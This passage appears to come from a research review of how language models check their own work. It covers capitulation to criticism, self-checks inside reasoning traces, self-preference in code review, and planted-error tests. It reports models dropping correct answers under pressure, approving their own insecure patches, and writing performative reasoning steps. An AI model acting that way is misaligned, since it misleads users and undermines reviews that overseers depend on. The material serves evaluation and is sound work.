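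Even accurate criticism may help little if it gives no reasons. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, telling small models only that their previous answer was incorrect raised accuracy by 2.45 percent on average. Part of that gain required no correction skill, because a model told that its yes-or-no answer is wrong can switch to the other answer.

Agreement among other reviewers can also push a model to change its answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four fairly small models the answers of six simulated colleagues, without reasons. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers when the colleagues disagreed with one another, and 62.9 percent when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a weaker effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7 to 51.5 percent. The questions that a model first gets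 wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

The floor can be high. In the same experiment, the models changed 25 percent of their answers even when all six colleagues said they were unsure. The rate was 7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 44 percent for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Comparing wrong drafts with right ones

Revision rates are more informative when wrong and right drafts are counted separately. Tanveer's self-review changed 32 of 48 wrong drafts (67 percent) and 3 of 52 right ones (6 percent). A reviewer that chose which drafts to revise at random would have similar rates for both groups, however many answers it changed.

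Two of Zhang's results on the yes-or-no reading questions show why the overall rate is a poor substitute. Each model answered 3,270 questions.

| Measure | OLMo-3.1-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| All answers changed | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Wrong answers changed | 96/463 (20.7%) | 122/349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers changed | 40/2,807 (1.4%) | 159/2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +1.7 points | −1.1 points |

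Llama changed twice as many answers and repaired a larger share of its errors, but it ended up less accurate. It had about eight right answers for every wrong one, so damaging 5.4 percent of the right answers affected more answers than repairing 35 percent of the wrong ones. Comparing the two percentages shows whether changes depend on correctness, but whether the review is worth having also depends on the ratio of right to wrong answers.

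The noise floor also needs to be measured separately for right and wrong answers, because wrong answers change more often than right ones even when a model simply answers again. Tao and colleagues' revision ratios don't account for this. Huang and Zhang subtract the control separately for right and wrong answers. They also average over questions that the model usually gets right and questions that it usually gets wrong, so that a drift back towards its usual answer cancels out. After these corrections, the challenge "I don't think your answer is right" made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers 65 points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, facing a user who was fairly confident of the opposite answer, abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

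Revision rates for right and wrong answers are comparable only if both count every changed answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models under pushback gave up 42 and 43 percent of their right answers but corrected only 12.5 and 14 percent of their wrong ones. That is a poor result for accuracy, but the second pair of figures leaves out wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the models revised right answers three times as often as wrong ones.

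The revision rate for correct drafts is also useful outside question answering. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model corrected its own speech transcripts. Working from the text alone, it changed 13 to 32 percent of the error-free transcripts, depending on the collection, and in one case turned "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing". When it also had the recording, it changed only 1 to 3 percent. Some of these figures are based on few error-free transcripts and include simple spelling changes, but the gap is large, and it did not show up in the overall error rate.

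A developer needs enough wrong drafts to make the comparison. If 3 percent of 1,000 drafts are wrong, there are only 30 errors. If the review changes six of them, the revision rate for wrong drafts is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 39 percent. If 40 percent of the drafts were wrong, there would be 400 errors, and the interval for the same rate would be about 16 to 24 percent. The test should therefore use tasks that the author model often gets wrong. Harder cases from the pipeline's own work are preferable, because a reviewer may handle errors in competition problems differently from errors in customer records.

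## Checks inside a reasoning model's own working

Reasoning models often write "let me double-check" in their working, sometimes several times before they answer. If these checks only repeat the model's earlier conclusions, the rubber-stamping starts before the draft reaches a reviewer, and the user pays for the extra tokens.

### How often the first answer changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 workings from each. Another model read each working and marked every line that stated a candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question or needs only a trivial last step. A program then graded each candidate. The researchers call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

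More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 points more accurate than first answers, depending on the model. The text after the first answer made up 17 to 48 percent of the tokens.

These percentages make the checks look less useful than they are. Under the marking instructions, every restatement counted as a new candidate, so a model that wrote its answer and then repeated it in a box added a confirming reflection without checking anything. The share of corrections also depends on how many first answers are right. If a model gets 90 of 100 first answers right and states an answer five times in each working, it produces 400 reflections. Even if it fixed all ten errors at the first opportunity, only 2.5 percent of those reflections would be corrections. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest model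 in the experiment, was close to this case, with 89 percent of its first answers right and between three and six candidates in a typical working.

The low rate is a worse sign for weaker models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 61.5 percent of its first answers right and finished at 64.4 percent, so its reflections removed a net 8 percent of its errors.

People checked 426 of the marked candidates and accepted 94 percent. That check could not reveal candidates the marking model had missed, and if the model missed an early mistake, the program would not record its correction. The program could also record a correction that never happened, if the model copied a first answer in the wrong form and a later one in the right form.

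### What it costs to cut the checks short

To test whether the text after a candidate answer matters, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as a small detector recognised such an answer, then had the model give its final answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the model's first and final answers when it reasoned in full, and its accuracy when stopped early.

| Problems | First answer | Final answer | Stopped at first answer |
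|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 77.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| AMC | 91.6 | 92.8 | 90.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 84.7 | 80.9 |

Reflection raised this model's score by 3.5 points on average. Stopping at the first answer lowered the score by 3.8 points and used 30 percent fewer tokens. A less aggressive method used another small model to predict which problems needed more reflection, and let Qwen3-8B continue to its third candidate answer on those. This used 24.5 percent fewer tokens and lowered the score by 2.9 points on average, and by 5.0 points on AIME 2025.

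The reflections therefore had some use, since cutting them short lowered accuracy by about as much as they had raised it. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, so the share of wrong answers rose from 15.3 to 18.2 percent, an increase of nearly a fifth. Whether saving a quarter of the tokens justifies that increase depends on how serious an error would be. With stricter settings, the same method saved 12 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

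The effect was largest where the first answers were already good. On MATH500's 500 problems, the model gave 28 wrong answers when it stopped early and 13 when it continued, so reflection removed about half of the errors. On AIME 2024, however, stopping early lowered the score by 4.2 points, even though the first answers scored only 0.4 points below the final ones. The detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had properly reached an answer, in which case the 4.2-point drop overstates the value of checking.

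### Training on more reflection

Models that write longer workings also tend to score higher, which is puzzling if reflection changes so few answers. To find out why, Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on workings with different amounts of reflection. They took successful workings from Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting each working after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems.

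Training on the longest workings gave scores 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and changes after the first answer for only 0.3. When the workings came from DeepSeek-R1, changes after the first answer contributed more, at 1.15 of 3.8 points. The researchers suggest that longer workings show a model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it get new problems right at the first attempt.

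All of these training examples ended in right answers, so they offered little practice in correcting mistakes. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the share of training problems whose working included a correction, from none to all. The trained models became no better at correcting themselves. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next candidate was right stayed between 5 and 6 percent for Llama and around 4 percent for Qwen. Copying examples of corrections may be a poor way to learn checking. The models that Chen and colleagues trained did get better at it, but their training rewarded correct verdicts on their own solutions.

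### Checks made before the first answer

The main objection to this research is that it counts only corrections made after a model's first answer. If a model fixes its leap-year rule before stating any answer, Kang and colleagues' method records a correct first answer and no correction. Some of the improvement in first answers after training could therefore come from better checks before that answer, although the trained models used about the same number of tokens to reach it whichever training set they had learned from.

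Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined checks on intermediate results, including those made before the first answer. They split the workings of four models into steps and had GPT-5 label them. About a third of the steps counted as reflective, meaning that they explicitly examined the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 divided these into changes of strategy and checks of an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58 percent of the reflective steps were checks, and about 85 to 95 percent of those checks confirmed the earlier result. A human expert who labelled 1,000 reflective steps agreed with GPT-5 on 89 percent of them and found that 54 of 482 checks (11 percent) had fixed an error.

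Even at that low rate per check, the rate per problem could be high, because a working with ten such checks would contain about one correction on average.

The labels are also a poor measure of how good the checks were. The researchers told GPT-5 to label a check successful only if it exposed an error and replaced it with a correct result. Any check that confirmed a correct result was therefore labelled unsuccessful, however careful it was, and so was a rubber stamp on a faulty step. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to grade the intermediate results and calculate recall, as with any other reviewer.

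Their suppression experiment is more informative. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a check, the software inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should proceed. Doing this for every detected check shortened the workings by 11 to 13 percent and reduced average accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The checks may contribute more to accuracy than these figures show, because some were not suppressed. The classifier paused for three steps after each interruption, and models sometimes resumed checking anyway.

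Long and colleagues then suppressed only the checks that looked unnecessary. For each check, the software found 30 similar ones from earlier workings and intervened if more than 80 percent of them had only confirmed a result. Average accuracy changed by +0.48, +0.57 and −0.88 points for the same three models, and the workings were 8 to 9 percent shorter. The results suggest that many checks are safe to skip and that the useful ones are partly predictable. The changes in accuracy are too small and uneven to show that suppression improves it, since QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points on one AIME competition and lost 2.9 on the next.

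### Inserting errors into the working

Counts of natural corrections can't show how a model would respond to a particular mistake. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests this by inserting errors into models' solutions. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as a moved decimal point or multiplication swapped for division, and the original model continued as if it had written the error itself. The researchers repeated the test with openings written by a different model. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for five of the models.

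| Model | School maths, no error | Error in own opening | Error in another model's opening | MATH-500, no error | Error in own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

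DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely, while the smallest models nearly always carried the error through to the end. Some models with no special training in reasoning also caught errors. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered opening used 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated with 1.5, then identified the mismatch with the problem and corrected it. QwQ recovered far less often when the opening came from another model, apparently because the unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checks.

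Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be unusually easy to catch, because many contradict the problem statement and a model would rarely make them itself. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model noticed the error, since a model that reasons at length can solve the problem again from the beginning.

Models can also recover without writing any correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted a wrong sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the working. In one case, the error led to an answer of $20 in the working, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18. On school mathematics, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its output) recovered silently in 55 to 78 percent of cases and corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected the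 error openly in 43 percent of cases and recovered silently in another 20 percent.

The models might have recovered silently because they remembered the answers, or because they ignored the faulty working and solved the problem afresh. The researchers tested the first explanation with newly written problems, and the second by hiding the question so that the model had only the faulty working to use. Silent recoveries still occurred in both tests. A log of the visible checks can therefore omit errors that the model corrects.

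Silent recovery was much rarer with the models' own mistakes. In the outcomes Phan and colleagues report for unaltered school mathematics, only 5 to 11 percent of wrong workings led to a right final answer. Part of the gap comes from selection, because a natural error still present at the end of the working is one that every earlier check missed. Even so, a developer who tests a model only with inserted errors is likely to overestimate how many of its own errors the model will catch.

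### What happens inside the model

Phan and colleagues also looked for the source of these recoveries in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations from runs with silent recovery, subtracted the average for ordinary successful runs, and called the difference a critique vector. This vector was associated with words such as "wait", "however" and "nope".

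Adding the vector to a model's activations made it better at finding errors in other solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one test, and subtracting it made the model worse. When Qwen3-4B continued from inserted errors, its accuracy was 77 percent normally, nearly 90 percent with the vector added and just above 50 percent with it subtracted. The vector therefore affects error detection rather than just correlating with it. But adding it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject correct solutions, as a more suspicious reviewer would. The gains on ordinary problems were small, and a few scores fell slightly.

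None of this shows whether an answer depends on a particular written check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested single steps by making small changes to their numbers and measuring how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects:

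score = ½ × (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|)

The second condition is especially important for checks. Even a working check may make no difference to the answer when the reasoning is sound, because it has no error to catch. Altering the earlier steps introduces an error that the check should catch.

Many steps had almost no effect in either condition. On competition mathematics, about 35 percent of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Most of these were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, a model simplified an expression to cot x and then checked it. Garbling the check changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion.

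The researchers also collected cases in which the altered steps misled the model even though a correct check followed them. Adjusting the model's activations made it follow the check and reach the right answer in at most about 51 percent of these cases, so it could have used some of the checks it ignored. However, the model had written each check while its earlier steps were still correct, so the test doesn't show that it would ignore a check it wrote in response to a real error.

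Altering one step can also understate its importance, because when researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea again later, as *Thought Branches* (2025) points out. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has the model rewrite its working from a given sentence onwards instead of scoring a fixed text. In its tests, sentences about planning or handling uncertainty affected the final answer more than calculations did.

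Another approach is to estimate when the model has settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the activations of nine models after each step to estimate how strongly each model favoured the right answer. Of the mismatches between the text and this estimate, 58 percent were steps written after the estimate had stopped changing. In 314 workings with such steps, the favoured answer never changed during any of them, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected the steps for their lack of change. Replacing the text of these steps is a better test. It lowered final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing nearby or random steps lowered it more.

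Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models. The activations revealed the final answer long before the text did, mostly on easy questions that required recall. But the models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the internal estimate also shifted sharply, so these passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

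A real change of mind need not be an improvement. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million workings and found that changes of approach partway through were rare and seldom raised accuracy. But prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain reliably raised accuracy. Like the suppression results, this suggests that checks are most useful where errors are likely.

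### Whether the habit carries over to a separate review

A model that often checks itself while reasoning can still be poor at reviewing its finished answers. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to critique and then refine their own solutions to AIME problems. The smaller model never wrote an informative critique, and the larger one did so in 8.5 percent of cases. After refinement, the smaller model's score rose by only 1.6 points and the larger one's by 0.8.

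The researchers then trained the smaller model on 1,730 examples, many of which included a critique and, where the solution was wrong, a corrected version. It scored 66.4 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1 percent after training on the same questions without critiques. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the model trained with critiques could use up to three rounds of review. But the untrained models' weak critiques show that checking often while reasoning doesn't guarantee a useful review afterwards.

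## Whether models go easier on their own work

A model may miss errors in its own draft that it would catch in someone else's. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favour its own text. If self-preference weakens a review, a developer can move the draft to a new conversation or give it to another model. But if the model misses an error because it doesn't know the right answer, a new conversation with the same model is unlikely to help.

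### The same error in two places

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* tests whether a model responds differently to an error depending on where it appears. In one condition, the error is planted in the model's own answer, as if the model had written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In one example, the planted answer to 1 + 1 is 3. The model ended its turn without correcting the 3 in its own answer, but corrected it when it was in the user's message.

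The main experiment tested 14 open models with no special training in reasoning. The test set had 286 trivial questions (such as which letter comes after A), 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and 448 solutions to harder problems containing errors that models had actually made. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models reached the right answer.

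| Problems | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as a proportion:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

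A model that corrects 20 errors in its own answers and 80 in users' messages has a blind spot of 1 − 20/80, or 75 percent. The models' average blind spot was 64.5 percent. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the models corrected many of the same errors when a user made them.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, with no training. Tsui attributes the problem to training data, because the usual example answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

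This experiment is weaker evidence about review steps than its numbers make it seem. Nobody asked the models to check their own answers, so a model could stop after the error. When the error was in a user's message, the message called for a reply, so some of the gap may come from being prompted to respond, and a review step always includes a prompt. The models also hadn't written the planted errors. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the position of the text in the conversation and warns that 64.5 percent is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

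The effect was much smaller for natural errors. Tsui showed three small models, in a user message, mistakes that each had made and left uncorrected. The models reached the right answer in only 4 to 11 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, and some of those successes may have come simply from a second attempt. The models may have failed on the rest because they didn't know how to fix the mistakes.

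### Rating code the model has just written

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main code-review test, they asked a model to write patches (proposed code changes) for real software problems and rate their correctness on a 10-point scale. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

The researchers varied where the patch appeared. In the baseline, the model saw it in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the "previous turn" format, the same patch appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply.

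AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measured how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counted as half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

For patches that GPT-5 wrote, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when the patch was shown in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was in the previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. This means the ratings ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in the new conversation, 8 in the previous turn and 11 in the same turn.

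Ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones, so the two groups' ratings overlapped more, and no single approval threshold can undo that added overlap. If the model had raised every rating by one point, AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have compensated by raising the score required for approval.

The researchers also had models review insecure patches that the models had written after reading misleading code comments. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4, a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias. Ratings shifted in the same direction in several other scenarios, including computer use. The shift was less consistent in question answering, where it tended to be larger for smaller models.

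Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a new conversation and attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than about half a point across the three versions. A developer therefore can't remove the bias just by telling a model that someone else wrote its last reply. Moving the patch to a new conversation is a more promising fix.

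### Reviewing in a new session

Song Tae-Eun's *Cross-Context Review* tests that fix. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and each piece contained five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, with three runs of each.

The table gives precision (here, the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error), recall, and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are. All figures are percentages.

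| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, draft and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

Reviews in a new session scored only 1.5 points higher than single reviews in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). A second review in the same session, with the first review visible, was significantly worse than a review in a new session.

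The paper's first version claimed a broader advantage for new sessions. Song later found that in one run of same-session reviews, 92 percent of the findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Those findings may not have been genuine model output, so Song excluded the run. With it included, the advantage over a single same-session review would still have been statistically significant (p = 0.043).

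A difference in language complicates even the result for second reviews. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the list of planted errors, while the new-session reviews were in English. A program matched findings to errors partly by shared keywords, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit. But the model may also review better in English.

The new-session reviewer that also saw the original request scored lower than the single same-session review, although Song did not test whether the difference was significant. If authorship were the main problem, both kinds of new session should have helped.

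Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same work to models from other companies. GPT-5.4's F1 score did not differ significantly from that of Claude in a new session, so this comparison showed no clear sign that Claude was easier on its own work. But the two models found partly different errors. Together, one review by each model found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two new-session reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models.

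### Favouritism or a hard question

Models can appear to favour their own work for reasons other than bias. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A weaker one may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to identify the right one. This second problem is especially likely to affect self-review, because a model's wrong drafts tend to come from questions that are hard for it.

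Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated difficulty from favouritism. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own inferior answer and a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

excess self-preference = chance of choosing its own inferior answer − chance of choosing another model's inferior answer

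If a judge on a given question chooses its own inferior answer 40 percent of the time and another model's inferior answer 35 percent of the time, self-preference accounts for only five percentage points, and poor judgement on that question accounts for the other 35.

The researchers applied this correction to reproductions of four earlier experiments, and poor judgement accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference. On one reading test, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers 30.0 percent of the time but chose other models' wrong answers 6.5 percentage points more often. But on a test of general helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B chose its own inferior answers 43.5 percent of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained as bias after the correction.

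*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with ten newer models. To remove differences in writing style, the researchers had each model pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated all the selections, including their own, without knowing which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But nearly every other judge also gave high scores to the selections of Kimi K2.6, which seemed to favour itself most. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale.

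In these ratings, labeling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. That is comparable to the weak label effect in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, which was half a point on a 10-point scale. The effect may depend on the task. When the models rated research proposals on a 10-point scale, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with checkable answers, where a reviewer can rely on more than its impression of quality.

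### Accepting a correction to its own draft

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026), which tested whether a model resists a valid correction to something it has just written. The drafts had to follow simple instructions, such as using only capital letters or including a particular word. A program confirmed that each draft broke an instruction and that a proposed edit fixed it without breaking any others, so no model had to judge whether the edit was correct.

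The model that wrote the draft decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. For comparison, a model from another family saw the draft and the edit in a new conversation and also decided whether to accept it. Each model repeated its decision three times. The table shows how often each model rejected the edits.

| Author | Drafts | Author rejects | Other model rejects | Gap (points) |
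|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

A positive gap would mean that models defended their own drafts more than other models did. The overall gap was −5.1 points (95 percent confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so there was no detectable difference. Taken at face value, the interval suggests that models are unlikely to be much more defensive of their own drafts than other models are.

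But Guey and Bougault acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The models that wrote the drafts all rejected edits at similar rates, while the other models' rates ranged from 9 to 44 percent. The large negative gaps for Claude and Llama probably reflect strict comparison models. If those models had been less strict, the overall gap might have been positive. No model judged its own draft in a new conversation, which would have changed only the setting.

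The experiment also included only good edits. A model that accepted every edit would have looked perfectly open to correction, so the results don't show whether the author models could tell good edits from bad ones. Their stated reasons for rejecting edits are weak evidence that they evaluated them. In 38 of 39 rejections, the stated reason was a flaw in the edit, such as an added name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, and in the other it was a preference for the original. However, a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, and another model classified the reasons.

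### How both findings can hold

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate a whole patch, so the reviewer had to find any errors. Guey and Bougault showed models a specific edit, which identified the problem and supplied the solution. A model could overlook errors in its own work and still accept a proposed correction. This is the most likely explanation for the different results. It matters in practice because a self-review step usually has to find errors before it can fix them.

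Differences in how the experiments conveyed authorship explain less of the gap between their results, because both main experiments placed the model's own work in its earlier turn. Guey and Bougault also ran a small pilot that only told models who had written the draft. The models accepted 44.3 percent of edits to drafts labelled as their own and 43.5 percent of edits to drafts labelled as another model's. This small difference is consistent with the weak label effect on code ratings, but it doesn't explain why real authorship mattered in one main experiment and not in the other.

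The experiments also used different models. The AUROC figures come from GPT-5's patches, while Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few mistakes on such simple instructions. Stronger models may be better at recognising their own work, but this is at best a partial explanation, because both experiments included Claude 3.5 Haiku and smaller models showed some of the largest shifts in the question-answering tests.

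Nor is leniency the only risk, since self-review in Tanveer's experiment rejected about a third of the right drafts.

### How to run a planted-error test

A planted-error test lets the developer measure recall without waiting for the author to make mistakes. The developer starts with drafts known to be correct, preferably from the pipeline's own work, and puts one deliberate error into a copy of each. For the leap-year function, the faulty copy might treat every century year as an ordinary year, which would give the wrong answer for 2000. The reviewer then receives each version in a separate call, with the pipeline's usual prompt. The developer calculates the reviewer's recall from its verdicts on the faulty versions and its false-rejection rate from those on the correct ones.

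The developer must first check that each planted error really is an error. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of code that describes computer chips. Of 120 supposedly faulty designs, six turned out to be correct and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers had seemed to miss.

A rejection should count as a catch only if the reviewer identifies the planted error, because a reviewer that objects to almost everything will reject most faulty drafts without understanding them. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 percent of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 percent. It is also a mistake to treat every other finding as a false alarm, as Song's scoring did, because the original draft may contain real errors that nobody planted. Someone should read a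 sample of the unmatched findings to check for these.

The errors have to be difficult enough to separate good reviewers from poor ones. In December 2026, an engineer who blogs as suwa_nobu planted five bugs in a 112-line program to test whether three coding tools would review it less carefully when told that it had already passed its tests or another AI's review. Claude Code and Gemini CLI found all five bugs in all 20 of their runs, and Codex missed one bug in two of its 20. With scores this close to perfect, the test could hardly show whether the reassurance affected detection.

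When told that an earlier review had found nothing, Claude Code stopped making the two to four minor comments it usually added. Under the strongest reassurance, Codex described 10 of the 23 bugs it caught as minor, compared with 5 of 24 without reassurance. A planted-error test should therefore record the severity the reviewer assigns to each error, especially if the pipeline blocks only serious ones. A technical fault caused the most misses. On Windows, Codex read the file's Japanese text as garbled characters and, in all 15 runs, missed a bug that depended on that text.

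Planted errors should also read naturally. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, used a model to insert contradictions into research papers. People who checked 50 of them judged that 34 percent did not fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice that a sentence like this is out of place without understanding the contradiction.

The mix of planted errors also affects the measured catch rate. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 planted errors spread evenly across categories and found that AI systems had particular trouble noticing omissions. If a pipeline's author often leaves things out, a test made up mostly of wrong numbers will overstate how many of its errors the reviewer catches. A developer can reduce this problem by planting errors in the proportions found in past incidents.

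Finally, the test needs enough errors. Fifty are enough to rule out a reviewer that approves everything, but too few to detect a modest difference between two prompts, because if a reviewer catches 40 of the 50, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is roughly 66 to 90 percent.

### Why a reviewer can pass and still miss its own errors

Mahmud measured how much tests with planted bugs can overstate a reviewer's ability to catch real ones. For each of 42 chip designs, the 12 models reviewed one version with a planted bug and another with a real bug from code that a language model had written. They missed the planted bug in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8 percent) and the real bug in 28 of 504 (5.6 percent). Their false-rejection rate was almost the same in both tests, at 21 and 22 percent. Mahmud suggests planted bugs are easier to catch because they usually change one visible symbol, while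 a real bug is part of code that a model generated to look right.

Those reviewers hadn't written the faulty code, so the comparison leaves out any effect of authorship. Khullar and colleagues found that prepared examples can hide that effect too. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own earlier work. A developer who tested a reviewer this way would expect almost perfect ratings, but might then get the 0.89 or 0.92 that the researchers measured when GPT-5 rated its own patches. Some of that gap could come from the change of reviewer. The drop from 0.99 when GPT-5 rated its own patches outside a new conversation is cleaner evidence of the bias, because the reviewer stayed the same.

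A test that places a prepared draft in the model's earlier turn may not be realistic. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can sometimes tell that they did not write such text.

A planted error, like an error inserted into a model's working, may be one the model would rarely make. Many of the model's natural mistakes come from information it lacks, and it will probably still lack that information when it reviews them.

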